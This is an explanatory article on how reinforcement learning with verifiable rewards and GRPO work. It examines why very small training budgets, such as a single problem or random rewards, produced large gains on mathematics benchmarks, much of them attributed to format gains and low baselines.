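# Large capability changes from very small amounts of reinforcement learning in language models

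## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works, and what makes a budget small

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the ones marked right more likely. RLVR comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. To see what RLVR has added, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before RLVR.

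Large gains are unsurprising when a model trains on thousands of problems with accurate rewards, but two 2025 experiments produced them with one of those conditions removed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open Alibaba model with 1.5 billion weights, on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used a full set of problems but assigned rewards by coin toss instead of checking the answers. The 7-billion-weight model in the same family still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Neither result would be expected if RLVR worked by teaching a model mathematics it did not know.

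### One training step, in order

Both experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the model's answers to the same problem.

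A step begins with a batch of problems. For each problem $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. It writes each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. One complete response is called a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per problem, and Wang and colleagues used 8.

Each rollout then gets a reward $r_i$. The original version of GRPO used a trained reward model to compute it, while RLVR uses a program. In the single-problem experiment, the program returned 1 if the final answer matched the stored one and 0 otherwise. Because the reward was based only on the final answer, a faulty derivation that reached the right number still got a 1.

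Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the rest of its group. It is the reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages in every group add up to zero because each reward is measured against the group's mean. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, even tokens that contributed nothing to the answer.

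| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A correct answer gets a stronger push when correct answers are rarer in its group. When all eight answers earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing. The formula then divides zero by zero, which implementations handle differently. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Shao and colleagues confirmed that identical rewards produce no learning by setting the probability of a reward to zero, which left the model unchanged.

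Unlike a constant reward, a reward set by a fair coin toss produces nonzero advantages in almost every group, because eight tosses all agree in only one group out of 128. These advantages are as large as those from a genuine reward, but their signs are unrelated to the answers. Each answer's advantage averages to zero over many tosses, so a systematic gain from such a reward needs explaining.

The last part of the step changes the weights. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the model that produced the rollouts and $\pi_\theta$ for the model as the updates change it. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the ratio

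$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

records how much more or less probable the token has become since sampling. GRPO adjusts the weights to increase

$$J(\theta) = \text{mean}_{i,t}\Big[\min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big)\Big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}} + c H,$$

where the mean runs first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and the problems in the batch. The last two terms are optional. Without them and without the clip function, the formula multiplies each token's ratio by its rollout's advantage, and raising it means making tokens from good rollouts likelier and tokens from bad ones less likely.

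Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one step. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range. Suppose a token in one of the two correct answers above had a probability of 0.10 at sampling. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its term in the formula grows from 1.73 to 2.08 as its probability rises to 0.12. Past 0.12 the term stays flat, so there is no incentive to raise the probability further. If the token is in a wrong answer, the incentive to lower its probability ends at 0.08. If that token's probability has instead risen, say to 0.15, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped value, so the pressure to lower it remains.

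*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but does not cap the ratio. All tokens share the same weights, so an update driven by other tokens can still push this token's probability past 0.12. Clipping nevertheless made a large difference on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39.

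Right after sampling, every ratio equals 1, so clipping cannot affect the first update. It can take effect only when the same rollouts are used for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update per round of sampling, so in principle clipping has no effect there. The limit is also proportional to the token's probability at sampling. A token that starts at 0.01 loses its upward incentive at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Some variants, including the one in *AgentMath*, raise the upper limit to give improbable tokens more room to grow. One explanation of the gains from random rewards relies on this asymmetry between improbable and probable tokens.

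The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. For each token, GRPO estimates it as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has doubled costs about 0.19, multiplied by $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04 and Wang and colleagues to 0.001; *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave the term out to encourage exploration.

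$H$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. A positive coefficient $c$ (0.001 in the single-problem experiment) favours more varied output. The entropy term doesn't depend on the reward, so training can keep changing the model even when rewards are uninformative or missing.

### What the scores measure

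The basic score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Researchers who sample several answers per problem report the mean accuracy. The companion measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems the quantity

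$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ of those answers includes a correct one. With 2 correct out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The tempting shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4 \approx 0.68$ is biased. The two measures can lie far apart: Codex, the code model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with a hundred.

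That distance suggests how a little training might do a lot. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a more recent 4-billion-weight model, on 120 hard competition problems. RLVR raised its pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% and its pass@16 from 30.00% to 40.00%. Before RLVR, the model could already solve three times as many problems in 16 attempts as in a typical single attempt. Training that only made it solve those problems reliably could have raised pass@1 by 20 points without adding any new ability. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light training, is called elicitation.

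MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and at five levels of difficulty. MATH's test set has 5,000 problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI paper, moved 4,500 of these into its training set and kept the other 500, picked uniformly at random, for evaluation. The AMC 2023 benchmark has 40 problems from two American contests for students in grade 12 and below. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 problems a year and is much harder for these models. All three benchmarks are too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, and researchers still use them mainly to compare small open models.

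A single problem counts for 0.2 points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC and 3.3 on one year of AIME. To reduce noise on the small benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran AMC and AIME eight times with random sampling and averaged the results, a score reported as average@8 or avg@8. They ran MATH-500 once at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token. Averaging reduces the randomness from sampling, but one year of AIME still has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so a gain of a few points on AIME is weak evidence, unlike a gain of 20 points on MATH-500.

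A program grades the model's responses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a tool called Math-Verify to compare the last answer that the model placed in a LaTeX box with the correct one. A response that never reaches a final answer scores zero even if its mathematics is good, and about 12% of the base model's responses to AIME problems had no final answer. Part of any increase may therefore be format gain, which comes from putting answers in the form that the grader expects. Scores can also change without any training. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% on MATH-500 as downloaded and 39.6% after their training software had saved the untrained model at a higher numerical precision; on AMC the two scores were 28.1% and 34.7%. They also report, by default, the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best average over six benchmarks, which somewhat inflates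 the result. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their checkpoint on separate validation problems.

Results on older benchmarks are also open to doubt, because problems that have been online for years may well be in a model's pretraining data, a defect known as contamination. AIME 2025 avoids this problem because its questions are newer than the training data of every model that Shao and colleagues tested. On that exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

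### Five meanings of a small budget

"A small amount of reinforcement learning" can refer to at least five quantities, and a run that is tiny by one of them is often ordinary or even large by another.

The single-problem run is small only in its number of distinct examples. To fill a batch, Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times, and the model wrote 8 answers to each copy, which makes 1,024 rollouts per step. They updated the weights 8 times per step. Over 2,000 steps, this comes to 2,048,000 rollouts and 16,000 updates. At up to 3,072 tokens per answer, the model may have written as many as six billion tokens. The comparison run on 1,209 problems used the same batch size, so cutting the dataset to one problem did not reduce the amount of sampling.

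A training budget can be small in the amount of information the reward carries. A reward of 0 or 1 gives at most one bit per rollout about whether the answer is correct, and a reward decided by coin toss gives none. Shao and colleagues trained a model on coin-toss rewards, but the experiment was otherwise normal, with 300 steps on problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000.

Some gains need very few training steps. Shao and colleagues tried several rewards, most of them faulty by design, and with nearly all of them the Qwen2.5-Math models improved markedly within the first 50 steps. The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took more than 100 steps when the reward was random. Wang and colleagues got the fastest gain without any reward. They switched off everything in the objective except the entropy term, and after 20 steps Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gone from 36.0%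 to 63.4% on MATH-500. Its average over six benchmarks rose much less, from 17.6% to 25.0%, and the 27-point gain on MATH-500 may not all reflect better mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues suspect that for some of their training problems the gain comes mainly from output format.

A run can also change few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. Update sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same to within 0.00001, ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%. Long runs can also produce sparse updates. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Even a sparse update can change many weights in absolute terms, and about 2.2 billion changed in the 7-billion-weight model with the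 lowest sparsity.

Finally, a trained model's output may differ from the base model's at few tokens. Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The trained model had been trained for 460 steps on a dataset of roughly 17,000 problems. The substitutions also affected more than 4% of the output, because each one alters everything the base model writes after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

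These differences matter when deciding when to test a model. A developer who tracked only the number of distinct training problems would have counted one while the MATH-500 score doubled. Counting steps is better, though one step meant a single update in *DeepSeekMath* and eight in the single-problem run. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps by default, and the whole rise from 36.0% to 63.4% under the entropy term fits between two neighbouring checkpoints. If scores can change this quickly, how often must developers test a model during training to avoid missing a change in its abilities? Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights doing competition mathematics, and applying an answer to far larger models, or to more worrying abilities, would need a separate argument.

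## Training on a single mathematics problem

Wang and colleagues tested how small an RLVR dataset can get before the results suffer, and they reduced it to one problem. In their April 2025 preprint, they reported only the total gains. In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, they also estimated that most of the increase was format gain.

### Choosing the problem

Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all of them for 500 steps. For each problem $i$ they recorded the model's accuracy in every pass through the data, $s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E}$, and they ranked the problems by the variance of that record:

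$$v_i = \text{var}(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E}).$$

A problem that the model always or never solves has zero variance in accuracy. The highest-ranked problems are those on which the model's accuracy changed a lot during training. Wang and colleagues told a reader on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, that these should be problems of medium difficulty. Producing the ranking requires a training run on the full set, so the experiment does not offer a way to train with little compute.

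In the top-ranked problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail varies jointly as the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's velocity $V$. At 8 miles per hour the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the model has to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. With $P = kAV^3$, the constant is $k = 4/(2 \times 512) = 1/256$, which gives $V^3 = 2048$ and $V \approx 12.70$. The dataset's stored answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

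The untrained model usually sets up the problem correctly, and any mistake is usually in the cube root. Of 128 sampled responses, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% gave 12.8. The reward program therefore rejected the model's most common answer, which was correct, and rewarded a rarer one that was off by 0.1. GRPO can still reinforce an answer this rare, because at a rate of 6.3% about 40% of groups of eight responses contain at least one 12.8, and each of those groups pushes the model towards it. The only mathematical content the model could learn from this reward was an incorrect rounding of a cube root.

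The 73.6% score on MATH-500 comes from training on a different problem, ranked thirteenth. It gives three points on a circle and asks for the value of $m$ at which the line $mx + y - 1 = 0$ cuts the circle in a chord of length 4. Its stored answer, 4/3, is correct, and the untrained model reached it in 21.9% of 128 attempts.

### Scores, and the checkpoints behind them

Wang and colleagues have a hundred checkpoints from a 2,000-step run, and by default they choose the one with the highest average score on six benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva Math (272 undergraduate science and engineering problems) and a 675-problem subset of OlympiadBench. When they compare training problems or remove parts of the method, they report the best score on each benchmark separately, so the MATH-500 and AIME scores in one row can come from different checkpoints. For the runs below,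 choosing the checkpoint by MATH-500 alone raises the MATH-500 score by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 at the best-average checkpoint | Six-benchmark average at that checkpoint | MATH-500 at its own best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 | 36.0 |
| Wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 | 74.0 |
| Circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 | 74.4 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 | 76.0 |
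| All 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 | 75.2 |

A score near 74% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of the four trained models means little. Training on one problem worked about as well as training on 1,209, and training on the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set was hardly better, with an average score of 36.7.

Alibaba had already trained the same base model further to answer questions, and that version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, scores 73.4% on MATH-500 and averages 35.6. Training the base model on a single problem brought it to almost exactly the same scores. When Wang and colleagues started from the Instruct version instead, training on one problem added only 1.2 points on MATH-500. Both results fit elicitation, since a model that already displays the abilities it gained in earlier training has little left to gain.

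The choice of problem mattered less than one would expect from the ranking. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them brought the model to between 64.0% and 74.4% on MATH-500 (best checkpoint for that benchmark). The problem ranked last of all 1,209 reached 72.2%, and only the wind and circle problems beat it. The two failures were a paper-folding problem with a wrong stored answer (54.0%) and a probability problem that was too hard for the model (45.0%). The model almost never earned a reward on either. The ranking may still be useful. On the 7-billion-weight model, the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5, against 40.2 for 16 random ones, and Wang and colleagues estimate that training on a roughly random problem gives a MATH-500 score 5 to 10 points lower than training on the best one.

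A problem's subject also did little to predict which subjects the model improved in. The model correctly answered 66.1% of the number theory questions in MATH-500 after training on a number theory problem, and 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem. Training on the circle problem even raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

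The results on other models are less consistent. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks, taken at the checkpoint where the average was highest. The single training problem is the wind problem.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
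| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

On the two Qwen2.5-Math models, training on one problem produced 95% and 87% of the gain from the full set. On the other three models it produced between 59% and 65%, though Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained so little from either that the two results were only 0.8 points apart. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long solutions of its R1 model, rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 with one problem, but its scores began to fall after about 100 steps. With 16 problems it improved for longer and reached an average of 47.9. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500, but its training was unstable, and scores fell before step 200 in almost every setup. Replacing GRPO with PPO made little difference on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which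 averaged 33.8 after PPO training on one problem.

Shao and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one problem, which raised its MATH-500 score by 24.4 points. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, examines when such findings hold and links the conflicting results to how well the model and the task are matched. The table is consistent with this, since the large gains were in models that Alibaba had built for mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained no models above 7 billion weights because they lacked the computing resources. They also did not train any models on code.

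### Gains after the model has solved the problem

The model's accuracy on its single training problem was close to 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the wind problem, the six-benchmark average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

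A group in which every answer is correct has advantages of zero, so a reader on Hugging Face objected that the model should stop learning once it solves the problem every time. Wang and colleagues replied that accuracy settles between 99 and 100 per cent, because the entropy term keeps the responses varied and a few of them are wrong. Suppose that 5 of the 1,024 rollouts in a step fail, each in a different group. Then 123 of the 128 groups contribute nothing, but in each of the other five the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 and the seven correct ones have +0.38 each. These advantages push the model strongly away from whatever caused the error.

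The measurements support this account. The gradient from the reward stays above zero after step 100. Without the entropy term, test scores improve little beyond step 150. Adding it raises the average by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 adds another 0.8. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy term moves the model towards new ways of writing solutions, while the reward penalizes those that make it get the already solved problem wrong. They leave a proper test to later work.

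Very late in training, the model's responses to the training problem became incoherent. At step 1,860, its answer to the wind problem contained a correct calculation surrounded by unrelated words from several languages and scraps of code. The same checkpoint scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and wrote readable solutions there. On one test problem, which asks for the roots of $(x-3)^3 + (x-7)^3 = (2x-10)^3$, it tried the rational root theorem, which it had not used in its earlier attempts. The incoherence began after about 1,400 steps of training on the wind problem, when the model had written about 1.4 million responses to it, and after about 1,800 steps on the circle problem.

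This makes it hard to judge a model's abilities from its training reward and responses alone. The training reward stayed flat while test scores climbed, and a developer reading the training responses after step 1,860 would have wrongly concluded that the model was ruined.

### Which part of the training does the work

Improvement long after a model has mastered its training data resembles grokking, in which a small network memorizes its examples and much later begins to generalize. Grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. To test whether this was grokking, Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem with parts of the objective switched off. They also changed the stored answer. In the table, "policy loss" means the clipped part of the GRPO objective, which is the only part that depends on the reward. Each score comes from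 the best checkpoint for that benchmark.

| Parts of the objective in use | Stored answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 12.8 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy term | 12.8 | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Policy loss | 12.8 | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy loss and weight decay | 12.8 | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| All | 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| All | 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
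| All | 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| All | a large arbitrary number | 64.4 | 9.6 |

Weight decay makes no visible difference, so the gain is not due to grokking. The policy loss alone produces nearly the whole gain. Small differences in the table mean little, because the full objective with the answer 12.8 scores 74.8% here and 74.0% in the comparison of training problems. Tripling the entropy coefficient lowers the score to 73.6%.

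The entropy-only run used no reward. Its score of 63.4% comes from step 20, and the score fell to zero soon afterwards, because a model under constant pressure to spread its probabilities ends up writing random text. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy term alone raised MATH-500 from 51.0% to 57.2% in four steps, while the same model reached 79.2% with a reward. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, entropy-only training reached 47.8% in ten steps, with a six-benchmark average of 19.5. Llama scored slightly lower when trained with a reward on the wind problem, at 45.8% and 19.0, and slightly higher when trained with a reward on the wind and circle problems together, at 49.4% and 21.0. Margins this small are weak evidence in either direction.

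Changing the stored answer also left much of the gain in place. Replacing 12.8 with the more accurate 12.7 made no notable difference. When the stored answer was a large arbitrary number, no rollout earned a reward, so every advantage was zero and most of the training effect came from the entropy term. This run scored 64.4%, close to the entropy-only run. The answer 4 is also wrong, but the model learned to repeat it because it sometimes gave that answer before training. The resulting MATH-500 score of 57.0% is lower than with no reward but 21 points above the starting score.

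Wrong answers did less harm when scattered over a large dataset. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the stored answers to 60% of the 1,209 problems, the average score across six benchmarks fell only from 35.9 to 34.6. With 90% corrupted, the average fell to 31.2. That was lower than the 35.0 from training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct answers.

### How much is format gain

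If a model can go from 36% to 64% without earning a reward, most of the single-problem gain cannot depend on information about correctness. To measure how much of the gain is independent of correctness, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response from which the grading program could extract a final answer, right or wrong. Training with this format-only reward brought MATH-500 accuracy to 65.4% when the wind problem was the only training example and to 65.0% when all 1,209 problems were used. The corresponding averages across six benchmarks were 29.2 and 28.7.

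In the NeurIPS abstract, Wang and colleagues report a gain beyond format of 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on average. These figures are the scores after training on the circle problem minus the scores of the format-only run on 1,209 problems ($73.6 - 65.0$ and $35.7 - 28.7$). By this measure, format explains 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 (77%) and 11.1 of the 18.1 points gained on average (61%). The remaining gain is probably real, since 8.6 points on MATH-500 is about three standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent samples.

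"Format" problems here include repetition as well as missing LaTeX boxes. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model boxed a final answer in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of its output got stuck in repetition. Asked for the roots of the cubic equation above, it wrote "Highlight" over and over and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues also had QwQ-32B, a larger Alibaba model, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. It judged 35.8% correct, compared with 36.0% for the grading program, so the program was not overlooking correct answers.

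Learning to stop repeating itself makes a model much more useful without making it better at mathematics. If the responses without a box had ended in answers that were correct as often as the others, the untrained model would have scored about $36.0 / 0.596 \approx 60\%$. This rough estimate is probably too high, since a model is more likely to get stuck on hard problems, but it is within 5 points of the format-only runs.

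Two results suggest that training on the single problem does more than teach the answer format. The share of boxed answers had already reached 97.4% by step 60, but MATH-500 accuracy rose another 4.2 points by step 1,860. Wang and colleagues also trained on only the hard part of the wind problem, the instruction to calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$. This gave an average of 30.0, compared with 35.0 for the full problem, and was only 1.3 points above the format-only run on 1,209 problems. They suspect that the full problem works better because solving it takes several steps, which leaves the model more room to vary its reasoning.

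### The same problem in the prompt

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested in-context learning, which requires no training. They placed the wind problem and a solution the model had written in the prompt before each test question. They did the same with four worked examples that Alibaba supplies for evaluating these models.

| | MATH-500, 1.5B model | Average, 1.5B model | MATH-500, 7B model | Average, 7B model |
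|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no example | 36.0 | 17.6 | 51.0 | 22.4 |
| Untrained, Alibaba's four examples | 49.8 | 18.0 | 59.2 | 21.7 |
| Untrained, wind problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| Trained on the wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

Adding one worked example to the prompt raises the 7-billion-weight model's MATH-500 score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 points from training. The prompted model scores higher than the trained model on three of the six benchmarks: Minerva Math (30.1% against 27.9%), OlympiadBench (41.3% against 39.1%) and AIME 2025 (13.3% against 10.8%). The example helps the smaller model less, and training that model works clearly better than prompting it.

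The benefit of putting an example in the prompt depends on the example and the model. In slides for their NeurIPS talk, Wang and colleagues report that the model does worse with the circle problem in its prompt than with no example, even though training on that problem works as well as training on the wind problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-72B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, prompting with the wind problem works slightly worse than prompting with Alibaba's four examples. Someone who did not already know which example to try could easily have missed the effect.

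This comparison matters more than the headline result for tracking capabilities during training. A developer who tested the 7-billion-weight model with a plain prompt before training would measure 51% on MATH-500, and later a gain of 28 points. With the wind problem in the prompt, the same model starts at 75% and gains only about 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from underestimating the model's initial ability.

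### The dispute over starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the untrained models' scores reported in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the single-problem paper, against those in Alibaba's own releases or in a standardized re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They concluded that most of the papers reported baseline scores that were far too low, and that in several cases the trained model scored below a properly measured untrained one. They attributed the low baselines to unsuitable prompts and sampling temperatures, poor answer extraction, tight limits on response length, and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

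Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, and two other papers had reported 64.8% and 63.6%. The complaint that the starting score is too low also applies to the single-problem experiment, where Wang and colleagues start the same model at 51.0%. Measured from 64.3%, their gain from training on one problem is 14.9 points instead of 28.2.

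A commenter under *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* pointed out that the critics had not run the trained models through the better evaluation, which might add 15 points to every score, both before and after training. The critics agreed that re-testing everything in one setup would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released their trained weights. Wang and colleagues do list their model among the materials they have made public. A uniform gain of 15 points seems unlikely, because the 1.5-billion-weight model boxes an answer in about 97% of its MATH-500 responses after training. Better prompts and answer extraction therefore have much less room to raise its score than they do for the untrained model.

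Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without examples to an untrained model with them, but they argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting alone if it is supposed to improve reasoning. The single-problem runs beat the best prompt that Wang and colleagues tried by 13.8 points on MATH-500 for the small model and by 3.8 points for the large one. A better prompt might erase the 3.8-point lead.

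Wang and colleagues have moved closer to their critics' position, though possibly not in response to them. Their abstract now includes the format-only comparison, and in their slides they suggest that a format reward, or the strongest available prompt, may become "a necessary baseline" for work of this kind. They also acknowledge there that these models' pretraining data contain benchmark problems, but deny that this overturns the single-problem result.

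### One designed problem for several sciences

In January 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University extended the idea beyond mathematics. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, they asked whether they could design a single problem that improves a model across the sciences, an approach they call polymath learning. They had strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and kept the problems whose answers the models agreed on. Another model then listed the mathematical skills each problem requires, and the team chose the problem that required the widest range.

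The winning problem describes a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs and asks how many photons of 400-nanometre light carry enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds between its strands. Eight of the pairs have three bonds each and three have two, which makes 30 bonds. Breaking them takes 20 kilojoules per mole each, or 600 in total. A mole of these photons carries about 299.3 kilojoules, so two photons fall just short and the minimum is 3. The stored answer is 2. Training on this carefully engineered example still worked, as it did with the wind problem, whose stored answer was also slightly wrong.

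Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, for 140 steps. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with 16 responses to each, for about 287,000 responses in all. They tested the trained model on questions from eight subject areas and compared it with the same base model trained on the whole MATH training set, on 1,389 problems selected from that set, or on one ordinary problem. They also tried putting single problems in the prompt as examples.

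| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average of eight areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no example | 20.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Untrained, DNA problem in the prompt | 18.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Untrained, prealgebra problem in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 19.4 |
| Trained on the MATH training set | 37.2 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| Trained on 1,389 selected problems | 38.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
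| Trained on the prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| Trained on the DNA problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the range of skills in the designed problem. But training on that problem gives an average score only 1.6 points higher than training on an ordinary prealgebra problem, so the design explains little of the rise from 6.4. In mathematics, training on one problem again matches training on more than a thousand.

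The biology scores warrant the same suspicion as the MATH-500 scores. Many of the test questions are multiple choice, and those from MMLU-Pro, one of the main sources, have up to ten options, so random guessing should score around 10%. A model that scores 5.1% is mostly failing to give answers that the program can grade. Putting a prealgebra problem in the prompt raises the score to 40.3%, and training on the DNA problem gives a score about 14 points higher. Training on one ordinary geometry problem gave the highest biology score of any run, 55.1%, but lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%. A change in how the model presents its answers could produce this pattern, whereas a general improvement in reasoning probably would not.

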